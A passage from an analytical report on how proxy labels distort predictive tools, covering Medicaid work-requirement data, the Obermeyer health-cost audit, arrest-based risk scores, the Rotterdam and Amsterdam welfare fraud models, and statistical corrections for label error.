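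By the end of August, at least 1,090 people had been refused or had lost coverage because of the test. Nebraska Appleseed's *MEDICAID Expansion Work Requirements*, from a group that opposes the policy, lists them as 557 applicants and 533 people already enrolled. Most of the other published results come from Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026), which is also critical of the policy but uses the state's own figures.

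| Outcome | Figure |
|---|---|
| Renewed because they met the activity requirement | 2,449 people |
| Share of those 2,449 who met the $580 threshold | 97% |
| Share of everyone renewed who were exempt, mostly as parents or medically frail | 61% |
| Share of enrollees losing coverage who hadn't provided requested information | 92% |
| Share of refused applicants with a similar procedural reason | 84% |
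| Further applicants who didn't get coverage for "any other reason" | 4,434 people |

These figures don't show how many people the state cleared from its records alone or how many it asked for proof. The 97% is the closest available estimate of the share cleared from records, since income is the easiest thing to look up, but some of those people may have sent in payslips. It also includes only people who passed. Someone who did 80 hours of unpaid work but couldn't document them isn't among the 2,449, so the figure can't show how well the records cover everyone who meets the requirement.

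The loss rate for renewals can be roughly estimated. If everyone who kept coverage was either exempt or had met the activity requirement, the 2,449 were 39% of about 6,300 people, and the 533 who lost coverage were about 8%. No similar estimate is possible for applicants, because it is unclear how many of the 4,434 were refused over the work test. Some may have earned too much or lived in another state. If the work test was the real reason in every case, the number of people refused or dropped would be 5,524 instead of 1,090.

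### What a missing reply means

The Georgetown Center for Children and Families concludes that the vast majority of these people lost out because of red tape, and not because they were neither working nor exempt. The first part is well supported: if the 92% and 84% apply to the 533 and the 557, about 960 of the 1,090 had a procedural reason on file. But the second part doesn't follow, because people who aren't working and have no exemption also have little reason to reply. The recorded reasons would be consistent with nearly all of the 960 being eligible, or very few.

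The reasons for coverage losses also don't distinguish bad data from bad paperwork. The state is supposed to write only to people whose eligibility it can't confirm from its records. If it followed this procedure, both the data and the paperwork failed each eligible person who lost coverage. Better payroll data would have made the letter unnecessary, and they might still have kept their coverage if the letter had been clearer.

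Nebraska has been accepting people's own declarations, which suggests that the letters matter a great deal. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here* (2026) describes this as a generous policy that makes the state an exception. Nobody there should lose coverage over a lost payslip, so those who did lose it must have missed the request, misunderstood it or chosen not to answer. Losses could be higher in states that insist on documents, although 29 of the 43 states in a survey quoted in the same paper planned to accept declarations, and only five had ruled that out.

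Wrong decisions can disrupt medical care. Eli McCrary of Omaha learned that he had lost his coverage when a hospital called to cancel his appointments, just as he was starting treatment for kidney cancer. He had also been through addiction treatment within the past year, according to Nebraska Appleseed, so the state may well have had claims that pointed to an exemption. The account doesn't explain why the state didn't use them. After a delay of more than two months, he got coverage again because he had turned 65.

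According to Tradeoffs, the Nebraska official in charge of the launch treats appeals as the sign that people are losing coverage wrongly. Appeals are a poor measure of wrongful losses because someone who never opened the first letter is unlikely to respond to the second with an appeal.

### Arkansas in 2018

Arkansas provides better evidence because researchers asked people there whether they were working. During President Trump's first term, CMS approved work requirements in 13 states, but only Arkansas and Georgia put theirs into effect. From June 2018, Arkansas applied its test to people aged 30 to 49. The state used data it already held to excuse many of them and told the rest to report 80 hours of activity every month, at first only through a website. Anyone who missed three months lost coverage until the end of the year. About 18,000 people had lost coverage by the time a federal judge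 halted the scheme in March 2019.

The health economist Benjamin Sommers and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 low-income adults by telephone, some in late 2016 and others in late 2018. They compared Arkansans aged 30 to 49 with younger and older Arkansans, who didn't yet face the test, and with people in Kentucky, Louisiana and Texas. The uninsured share of the 30–49 group rose from 10.5% to 14.5%, and employment did not increase significantly. More than 95% of the people the policy targeted appeared to meet the requirement already or to qualify for an exemption. About a third of those targeted had heard nothing about the policy.

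The survey relied on what people told interviewers about their work and health, and the 95% figure covers everyone the policy targeted, not just the 18,000 who lost coverage. People who weren't working were probably overrepresented among the 18,000. But so few people failed the test that they seem unlikely to account for most of the losses. Missing records and missing reports must have accounted for much of the rest.

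### Using records only to clear people

The Arkansas results strengthen the case for automatic checks, because people whom a state clears from its own data can't lose coverage by missing a letter. Dan Brillman, who runs Medicaid at the federal level, has said that people whom the data show to be working "should not have to track down paperwork to prove it". If a coarse record wrongly clears someone, as with the waitress, the programme insures a person who failed the test for one month, but if it wrongly fails someone, that person can lose cancer treatment. Since the second error is so much worse, it makes sense for states to accept averages and old wage reports as grounds for clearing people, but never as proof that someone failed.

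CMS has a reason to limit that generosity, because it wants decisions that auditors can check, and a state that clears people on weak evidence will cover some whom Congress meant to exclude. But the rule is already close to this approach. States must check all their reliable data before they ask for anything, and they can't refuse or drop anyone based on those data without giving them a chance to respond. The weakness is the 30-day limit. A state may not treat missing data as failure, but it can still end a person's coverage if the data are missing and nobody replies in time.

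On 13 November 2026 CMS announced that, until the end of June 2027, states may run the test without refusing or dropping anyone who fails it. States have until 11 December to decide, according to CBS News' *It's the paperwork, not the work, causing enrollees to lose Medicaid*. Casolo (2026), in *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement*, lists Connecticut and California among the first to say they will use this option. For six months, these states will have the names of people who would have lost coverage but still have it. The states could telephone a few hundred of these people and ask whether they were working, caring for someone or ill, and whether they had seen the letter.

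## Trained models compared with better measures of need, crime and fraud

Researchers can check a model trained on a proxy label by obtaining a closer measure of the target quantity for the same people, then comparing people who received equal scores. For example, if one group is sicker than another at the same score, the score understates the sicker group's need relative to the other group's.

Few people can do such an audit. Companies that sell prediction software usually keep the details private, and developers often choose a proxy because nobody has recorded a more direct measure. The best-known audit used data from a hospital that had both bills and medical records for the same patients.

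### Health care costs as a measure of illness

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which gave people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied such tools to about 200 million people a year. The data came from one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, so the results describe how one product worked there at that time.

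The main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. All were insured, 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the public programme mainly for older people. The software predicted each patient's total medical spending for the following year from a year of insurance claims data, which included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

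The researchers measured need more closely by counting the chronic conditions active in the year the software was predicting. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more conditions on average than white patients (4.8 versus 3.8). Laboratory results also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores, and their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 points higher.

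An auditor who had only the bills would have passed the software, because it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, they cost $35,541 and $34,059. But the relationship between cost and illness differed between the groups. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and still cost $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific conditions.

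Averages also hid the problem. Black patients cost more on average than white patients ($8,442 a year, compared with $7,540) because they had more chronic conditions (1.9, compared with 1.2). Someone comparing only the average costs could easily have concluded that the health system was spending generously on Black patients.

Lack of insurance can't explain the gap, since everyone in the sample was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients had more trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, and that distrust and doctors' attitudes also reduced the care Black patients received. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. The audit measured the difference in spending but couldn't determine how much each of these causes contributed to it.

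### Training the model on a different label

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. One predicted total costs, another predicted "avoidable" costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They tested all three on patients left out of the training data. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

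| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, although neither model used race. Compared with the patients selected by the cost model, these patients accounted for about 40% more of the chronic conditions and about a quarter less of the spending.

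The much larger figure in most summaries of the study, 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers started with the 3% of patients the original software ranked highest, of whom 17.7% were Black. They then replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which no model can predict exactly, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label could achieve at that hospital.

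Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, but they corrected little of the problem. About 19.2% of the patients who joined the programme were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients had been picked at random from each band of scores, at the rates doctors enrolled them, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health in each band had been picked.

### The case for predicting cost

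An insurer could reply that cost was the right thing to predict. Care management is expensive, and one of its purposes is to save money, so it makes sense to offer it to the people who will cost the most. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms in 2016, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. On this view there was no proxy data error, because the insurer wanted to find expensive patients and the software found them about equally well in both groups. Critics could still object to the insurer's goal.

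The argument is coherent, but it doesn't fit this programme very well. The software's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs. Even an insurer that cares only about money can save only the costs the programme prevents. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management works mostly by preventing medical emergencies, and it raises spending on primary care and help at home. A patient awaiting an expensive planned operation may have a very high predicted cost but nothing to gain from a care manager.

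The experiment with labels supports this objection. The model trained on total costs picked out patients who accounted for 18.7% of avoidable costs, while the model trained on avoidable costs reached 21.5%, so the insurer had a better label for its own purpose. Choosing patients by their predicted chronic conditions would have captured 18.2%, almost as much as the total-cost model. Avoidable cost is still a proxy, since the insurer wants to know how much the programme would save on each patient, and nobody can observe the same patient both with and without it.

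### What the manufacturer and later researchers did

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

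That is strong evidence that the label caused most of the disparity, because the inputs and training procedure stayed the same. It doesn't show that hospitals received a corrected product. In 2019 the researchers were working unpaid with the manufacturer on a better version, which they hoped would go into a future release. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that eight of the largest American health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment on the findings.

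Later researchers have used the case mainly to test methods. Using the synthetic patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues released, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the effect of leaving out inputs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used the same three labels to test whether an analyst could spot the biased one from a small sample. Its method, AEquity, needed only 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, to identify the fairest of the three. This could greatly reduce the data needed for early checks, but only where someone has already recorded a better label for at least some patients.

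*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a measure of need, so reviewers must also ask an ethical question about what a proxy represents. This seems to underestimate conventional checks, because comparing a proxy with another measure of the same thing, separately for each group, is a standard test of validity. That comparison exposed the problem here, but the software's users had apparently not made it.

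### Clinical tools built from the data at hand

Cost was an easy label to choose because insurance claims already included it for every patient. *Burying the Lead* (2025), a survey by Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues in the proceedings of AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, looked for the same pattern in newer clinical software. They searched Scopus and PubMed for papers from January 2023 to June 2024 about tools that help clinicians make decisions by analysing the text of electronic health records. The search returned 72 results, and ten remained after they removed duplicates and papers that didn't describe the development of such a tool.

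For each paper, they worked out from the stated clinical goal what the model should predict and who should have assigned the labels, then compared this ideal target with the one the developers had used. For three of the ten models, the target didn't match the goal, and in all three cases the available dataset had determined the choice of target.

| Developers | Clinical goal | What the labels recorded |
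|---|---|---|
| Abdel-Hafez and colleagues (2023) | Sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by the hospital's priority criteria | Past decisions, which didn't always follow the criteria |
| De Hond and colleagues (2024) | Find cancer patients whose depression doctors are missing | Diagnosed depression, so patients whom doctors had missed counted as not depressed |
| Fudickar and colleagues (2024) | Match patients who have lower back pain with the best treatment | The treatment to which each patient was referred, with no record of whether it worked |

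The depression label is the most self-defeating of these because the tool was supposed to find people whom doctors overlook, but its training data labeled those people as not having depression. The developers knew this and tried several substitute labels, but none was good enough.

All three teams discussed the problem openly in their papers but continued with their projects. Kernahan and colleagues found that the developers justified this by turning to goals that the data could support, such as saving clinicians time or showing that an extra source of data improved the predictions. The summaries left out the caveat. The abstract of the back-pain paper refers to "suggesting optimal treatments", so a hospital manager who read only the abstract could not tell that the model had learned just what clinicians usually choose.

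These projects are defensible as early research. A model that copies good clinicians could be useful even if it can't improve on them, and sorting referrals faster may be worthwhile in itself. But a tool that repeats past mistakes more quickly could also make them harder to notice, and none of the three papers addressed whether clinicians wanted the time saving without the improvement in quality.

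Kernahan and colleagues acknowledge that the survey can't show how common such labels are. Even if the ten papers were a random sample, finding such labels in three of them would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The researchers also didn't certify the other seven models as valid. They had only the published descriptions, and developers who hadn't noticed a mismatch wouldn't have described one.

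### How far arrests track violent crime

Courts in the United States use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial and on parole. Developers usually train these tools on re-arrest, although judges want to know about reoffending. Drug arrests are an especially poor measure of offending because they depend heavily on where police search. Many researchers have therefore preferred arrests for violent crime, where officers have less discretion. The racial make-up of people arrested for violence also roughly matches that of the offenders victims describe in national surveys.

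Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this preference using police reports from 16 states between 2007 and 2016. They kept incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. This left about 3.5 million offences, more than three-quarters of them simple assaults. For each kind of crime, they calculated how often the police arrested the offender.

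| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Among violent crimes known to the police, white offenders were more likely to be arrested than Black offenders, contrary to what many critics of risk scores would expect. Most of the gap comes from differences between places. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each area, the police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders, so its low arrest rate lowered the statewide rate for Black offenders. Detroit had the same effect on Michigan's figures.

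Some of the gap remained within individual police agencies. The researchers tried to explain it with a regression that accounted for weapons, injuries, the relationship between victim and offender, and other details. For robbery, the odds of arrest were about 27% higher for a white offender than for a Black one in similar circumstances. For assaults the difference was 3% or 4%, and for rape and murder it wasn't statistically significant. But the estimates changed, and sometimes reversed, when the researchers gave some kinds of incident more weight. Being white was generally associated with a higher chance of arrest when the victim was white, but the difference was smaller or even negative when the victim was Black. Fogliato and colleagues therefore warn against quoting any single number as the effect of race.

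Differences in arrest rates between places and offences affect risk scores whatever their cause. Suppose two people, one in Nashville and one in Memphis, each have a 40% chance of committing one simple assault that comes to the attention of the police. If local arrest rates apply to them, the person in Nashville has about a 22% chance of re-arrest and the person in Memphis about 10%. A model trained on re-arrest would rate the person in Memphis as about half as dangerous. It would also tend to underrate the risk from people likely to commit rape, because only about a quarter of known rapes led to an arrest. The inputs have the same fault, since a list of past arrests leaves out most offences of the kinds that rarely lead to arrest.

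The earlier example of two people with identical arrest records relied on a common assumption that an offence in a heavily policed neighbourhood is more likely to lead to arrest. In the 16 states, however, police agencies with larger shares of Black offenders had slightly more officers per resident but lower arrest rates for simple assault. This comparison between agencies does not measure differences between neighbourhoods within a city, and drug crime may well follow the assumed pattern. Still, it suggests that correcting for over-policing could make a model of violent crime worse.

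Fogliato and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the low arrest rates. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data couldn't distinguish between these explanations or rule out differences in how agencies record crime.

The study compares arrests with offences, but it doesn't audit a particular risk score. The reports contain no identifiers for offenders, so nobody can use them to follow one person from release to a new crime. They also cover only offences the police learned about. In 2019 victims reported about two in five violent crimes to the police. If that share applied here, about one violent offence in five would have led to an arrest. Where the police caught no one, the offender's recorded race presumably came from a victim or witness, who could have been mistaken.

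### What a fraud label records

A welfare agency that wants to predict fraud has an even less direct label. It can train a model only on people it has already investigated, and the label records what the investigators could establish. The data therefore leave out people who never came under suspicion, and anyone who hid cash wages from the investigators is labelled honest.

The way officials choose whom to investigate can make two groups look different in the data when they are not. Suppose 20% of women and 20% of men on benefits break the rules. Investigators follow up tips about 100 women and find that 60 have broken them. They also check 100 men at random and find that 20 have. Even though every label is correct, a model trained on these 200 cases will learn that women are three times as risky as men.

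From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model with this kind of training data. Each year it ranked the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and officials investigated about the top 1,000. The model, which the city built with the consultancy Accenture, combined 500 decision trees and used 315 inputs, including age, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Reporters obtained the model and its training data and described their findings in Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*, part of an investigation published in March 2023.

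The training cases came from random checks, anonymous tips and campaigns aimed at particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. About half were labelled "yes fraud", which also covered honest mistakes. When the city checked recipients at random, only about 21% had broken a rule. Age had by far the most influence on the score, and younger people scored higher, but the data included just 52 people under 27, whereas a representative dataset of the same total size would have included about 880.

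Rotterdam's evaluation found that the model was 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. If 21% of randomly selected people had committed fraud, about 32% of the people the model selected would have, and roughly two-thirds of those it sent to investigators would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the model's accuracy curve for the reporters, called it "essentially random guessing". Her description is a little harsh if the city's figure is right, but a 50% improvement is a small benefit for a model that uses 315 pieces of personal information, and some of the investigations involved home visits.

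Lighthouse Reports tested the model by changing one characteristic at a time and recalculating everyone's score. People were 2.2 times as likely to land in the high-risk group when everyone was listed as having poor Dutch instead of good Dutch, and 25% more likely when everyone was listed as a woman instead of a man. The reporters couldn't determine from these tests whether the scores were wrong, because they didn't have the fraud labels and couldn't tell which people the city had selected at random.

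Rotterdam could have done the full audit. Its random checks were the closest available measure of rule-breaking, and they covered people whom no tip or campaign had singled out. Comparing the results of those checks for men and women with equal scores would have shown whether the model exaggerated the risk for either. The city had written code to test whether the model flagged some groups too often, but never ran it. It paused the model in 2021 after government-backed auditors warned of biased results, according to a copy of the story published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

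### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried much harder to test its model before relying on it. Smart Check scored new applications for welfare and marked some of them as worth investigating. It used 15 inputs on subjects such as housing, income and assets, none of which stated an applicant's gender or nationality. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those cases. It gave reporters its code and ran their tests on the confidential data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* presents the results.

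The training label recorded whether staff had considered an earlier application "investigation-worthy", a term the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, although staff normally marked only about 7% of people for investigation.

Before putting the model into use, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. To try to get a better measure, it had experts re-examine the applications the model flagged. In this test, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as those with Western ones.

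Under the old procedure, staff were somewhat less likely to investigate non-Dutch applicants without good reason, so the model had not simply reproduced a bias in their decisions. Biased labels can make a model unfair, but so can selective training data or inputs that work better for some groups, and the comparison didn't separate these causes.

Which group the model treated worse also depended on the measure of fairness. In one set of figures, the original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. But among the applicants it flagged, 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch were flagged wrongly. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

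The city then reweighted the training cases by nationality, which removed most of that disparity on the earlier applications. It piloted the model on live applications in the middle of 2023. There the disparity reversed, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than others. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The model led to more investigations, but the share that were justified hardly improved. In November 2023 the city announced that it was abandoning the model.

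Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a cut-off that was too low, as one would expect when half the cases in the training data were suspicious. Nobody has a good explanation for the reversal. The applicants may have changed, or the staff may have judged them differently, and if the pilot was small it could have been partly chance. The city's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, marks the model as out of use. But the entry, last changed in September 2025, still states that the model can identify which applications to investigate better than a member of staff can, although the pilot found almost no sign of that.

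Guo and Geiger (2025), in *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, ask whether such programs can ever be fair. Smart Check is a weak test of that question because its target was never clearly defined. An application could be worth investigating and still turn out to be valid. The experts who checked the model's results made the same kind of judgement that had produced its labels, and during the pilot they reviewed applications the model had already flagged as suspicious. The city trained staff not to trust the model too much, but a blind review of flagged and unflagged applications mixed together would have provided better evidence.

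### When the better measure shares the fault

The hospital's count of chronic conditions is also a proxy for health, because it includes only the conditions doctors have diagnosed. People who see doctors less often will therefore seem healthier than they are. Suppose that, at some score, Black patients have an average of six conditions and white patients four, and that doctors have diagnosed 80% of the Black patients' conditions and 95% of the white patients'. The hospital's files would then show averages of 4.8 and 3.8, the same as Obermeyer and colleagues found, and the gap would appear to be 26% when it was actually 50%.

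If gaps in diagnosis are the main fault in the records, the audit understated the problem and its central finding still holds. The fault is more serious for the model trained on chronic conditions, because it would learn those gaps along with the illnesses. Blood tests help, since a laboratory result doesn't depend on a doctor's opinion of the patient, but the records contain a result only if someone ordered the test.

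The direction of the error is harder to guess for crime. If some offenders' victims are less likely to call the police, police reports will understate those offenders' crimes, and comparing arrests with reports won't reveal the undercount. So the most useful comparison is with a record that someone else made for another purpose, as in HMRC's payroll check.

Coston and colleagues describe a check on the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child-welfare hotline staff in Pennsylvania decide which reports to investigate. The tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home, which is partly the agency's own decision. Researchers therefore compared its scores with hospital data and found that children with high scores were also more likely to need treatment for an injury. They concluded that removal was a reasonable proxy for harm.

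Hospital injury records are better evidence than another agency record would be, because hospital staff don't decide who goes into foster care. But the health-cost model would have passed the same test. The 3% of patients with the highest predicted costs had 10.5% of all the active chronic conditions, yet the model still underestimated Black patients' health needs. To detect a similar fault in the screening tool, researchers would have to compare injury rates among children from different groups with the same score.

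## Tests of the remedies: better labels, statistical correction and human review

An organisation that knows its label is flawed can look for a better one, correct the errors statistically, have staff review the results, treat a prediction only as a reason to ask questions, or decide not to automate. Researchers have tested some of these remedies much more thoroughly than others. In the most successful tests, they already knew how the proxy went wrong, which an agency would usually have to find out for itself.

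### Questions to ask about a label

A bad label wastes the least work if designers find it before anyone trains a model on it. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, each of which designers can turn into a question. The table applies these questions to a proposed tool that would help child-protection hotline staff decide which reports to investigate. The target is whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year if nobody investigates. The proposed label is removal from home within two years. Some answers draw on hypothetical ones that Coston and colleagues wrote for a similar tool.

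| Aspect | Question | Answer for removal from home |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Yes. Agencies usually remove children because they believe them to be in danger. |
| Content validity | Does the label cover the whole target and nothing else? | No. It misses harm that never leads to a removal, and it partly measures the agency's own decisions. |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with an accepted measure of the same thing? | Unknown. Experienced caseworkers could assess a sample of children without seeing the scores. |
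| Discriminant validity | Does it track something else instead? | Possibly poverty. Designers should check whether the scores predict a family's income better than they predict harm. |
| Predictive validity | Does it anticipate related events that the model didn't use? | Partly. In Allegheny County, children with high scores were more likely to need hospital treatment for an injury. |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what researchers already believe about the target? | Testable. Children whom a stable relative often looks after should tend to have lower scores. |
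| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on it? | Some families will face needless investigations. An investigation also makes a removal possible, which then enters the data. |

Coston and colleagues add questions about where the data came from. Later hotline calls, unlike removals, are on file for every child, but people are more likely to report poor families and families of colour, whatever the actual risk. The population can also change. In their example, a state starts requiring teachers and sports coaches to report suspected abuse, so the hotline receives calls that nobody would have made when the training data were collected.

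The designers of the Allegheny tool used both labels, although neither is good. They trained one model to predict removal and another to predict a further call, and the tool shows staff the higher of the two scores across all the children in a report. Staff are therefore less likely to overlook a child whom one model misses. But the tool also passes on false alarms from either model. For example, a family that neighbours report too readily can get a high score even if the removal model gives it a low one.

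There is much less evidence that asking such questions changes what designers build. Coston and colleagues describe their protocol as an outline that they planned to develop by studying how practitioners work, and they say the protocol alone can't justify using an algorithm. Neither they nor Jacobs and Wallach report a trial in which a team answered the questions and then chose a different label. The three clinical teams described earlier carried on even though they had noticed that their labels didn't match their goals.

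Coston and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no checklist encourages people to assume that the tool will go ahead, so they prefer to ask first whether a predictive model is appropriate at all. They also suggest independent review, similar to the ethics boards that approve research on human subjects. That seems the more important suggestion, because designers with only one dataset have a strong reason to accept its label. Frontline staff could also help, but *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (2020), which covers research on algorithms in US child welfare, found only one study that had consulted child-welfare workers about their concerns and needs.

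### Correcting for known error rates

If designers know how often a label is wrong, they can allow for the errors. Suppose a yes-or-no label is positive for a share *a* of the people whose true outcome is negative, and negative for a share *b* of those whose true outcome is positive. Then

recorded share = (1 − *b*) × true share + *a* × (1 − true share)

which rearranges to

true share = (recorded share − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

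With *a* at 10% and *b* at 30%, a recorded share of 34% implies a true share of 40%.

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, build this correction into training. Training normally penalizes a model for each prediction that differs from the label. Under their method, with the same error rates, the penalty for a case labelled positive is 1.5 times the penalty for a positive outcome minus 0.5 times the penalty for a negative one. Over many cases, the effects of the wrong labels cancel out, and the average penalty equals the one the model would have incurred with the true outcomes.

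They also let the error rates vary with the decision. To show why, they used the health-cost data that Obermeyer and colleagues released to measure how often high costs wrongly indicated high need and low costs wrongly indicated low need. The false positive rate was 37% in the whole population but 64% among patients in the care programme, while the false negative rate was 38% and 13% respectively. Patients in the programme probably cost more because nurses and doctors were watching them more closely.

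Using the wrong pair of error rates can give impossible results. If 40% of the patients in the programme had high needs, about 73% would have high costs. Applying the formula to that 73% with the population's error rates would give an estimate that 145% had high needs.

If doctors treated most of the sickest patients, the untreated patients in the files are healthier than patients in general. To correct for this, the method also gives extra weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. This works only if the files contain every fact that affected both the decision to treat and the outcome.

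### What the correction achieved

Guerdan and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data, where they knew every true outcome. They trained models on 60,000 cases to predict what would happen to people without treatment, and repeated each test ten times. The table gives the average accuracy for three of the five pairs of error rates they tried.

| Model | 0% false positives, 40% false negatives | 20% of each | 40% false positives, 0% false negatives |
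|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores label errors and treatment | 54.2% | 54.9% | 46.8% |
| Allows for treatment only | 51.4% | 75.1% | 61.9% |
| Full correction, error rates estimated from the data | 69.1% | 66.6% | 64.6% |
| Full correction, error rates known | 73.7% | 72.5% | 75.0% |
| Trained on the true outcomes | 77.1% | 77.0% | 76.9% |

With known error rates, the correction came within about five percentage points of a model trained on the true labels. With estimated rates, it was much less reliable. When both kinds of error were equally common, it did worse than the uncorrected labels, because equal errors don't move anyone's recorded risk from one side of 50% to the other. It also did slightly worse than the uncorrected labels in one of the two settings left out of the table.

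To estimate the rates, designers need two facts about the true outcome, which the paper calls anchors. One possible anchor is a group of people with no risk, since any positive labels among them must be false. Another is a group certain to have the outcome, and a third is the outcome's overall frequency. A false anchor creates new errors. Suppose the labels are perfect, but even the people at highest risk have only an 85% chance of the outcome. A designer who believes they are certain to have it will conclude that the labels miss 15% of positive outcomes, and will raise a correct risk estimate from 17% to 20%.

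This happened in tests on two real datasets, one from Oregon's 2008 lottery for public health insurance and the other from a trial of job training. The researchers treated the recorded outcomes (a newly diagnosed chronic condition in Oregon and unemployment in the training trial) as the truth, then reversed some of them. Since nobody can observe the same person both with and without insurance or training, they scored each model by how well it recovered the average effect.

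The corrected models did about as well as one trained on the original outcomes when the error rates were known, but when the rates were estimated, the results depended on the anchors. Assuming that somebody was certain to fall ill gave poor estimates, because the highest risk predicted by a model trained on the original outcomes was about 85%. Combining the true overall rate with the assumption that somebody had no risk worked well. The researchers could tell which anchors were false only because they had the original outcomes, and an agency that needs the correction doesn't have them.

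The experiments also leave out the kind of error that has caused the most concern, which is error that is more frequent for some groups than for others. The method assumes that, for a given treatment, the label is wrong equally often for everyone. Under that assumption, the health-cost label couldn't have been worse for Black patients than for white patients. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is unreasonable in that case and suggest combining their method with others that allow for group differences. An agency would then need a pair of error rates for every combination of group and treatment.

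### Modelling how the proxy arises

A Bayesian measurement model can allow for such differences. It treats the true outcome as unobserved and describes how that outcome produces the label. The analyst gives each unknown a range of plausible values, called a prior, which the data then narrow as far as they can.

*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) applies this approach to diabetes in the United States, with diagnosis as the proxy for the disease. An earlier study had estimated that 16% of diabetics with health insurance were undiagnosed, compared with 29% of those without it. If 140 in every 1,000 people in each group have diabetes, doctors will have diagnosed about 118 per 1,000 insured people and 99 per 1,000 uninsured people. A model trained on diagnoses would wrongly associate being uninsured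 with a lower risk of diabetes.

The measurement model assumes that everyone has an underlying disease severity. People have diabetes if their severity passes one threshold, and are diagnosed if it passes a higher one. The threshold for diagnosis is higher still for the uninsured. Mikhaeil and colleagues set the gaps between the thresholds to match the 16% and 29%. They then trained the model on whether people in a national health survey said they had been diagnosed, and checked its predictions against the survey's blood tests.

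Two ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk of diabetes. The one that used insurance status did worse, particularly for the uninsured. The measurement model's predictions closely matched those of a model trained on the blood tests, for both groups. Its accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 85.8% for the ordinary models, but accuracy is a poor measure of the benefit here. If about 14% of people have diabetes, a model that predicted no diabetes for anyone would also be right about 86% of the time. The main benefit is that a clinic using the measurement model to choose whom to test would overlook uninsured people less often.

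This is the most convincing of the statistical tests, because the errors in the labels arose naturally and the researchers had a direct measure of the target. But the method needs such measurements, and somebody had to test the blood of insured and uninsured people to get the 16% and 29% figures. The researchers describe the example as a demonstration of the method, not a full case study.

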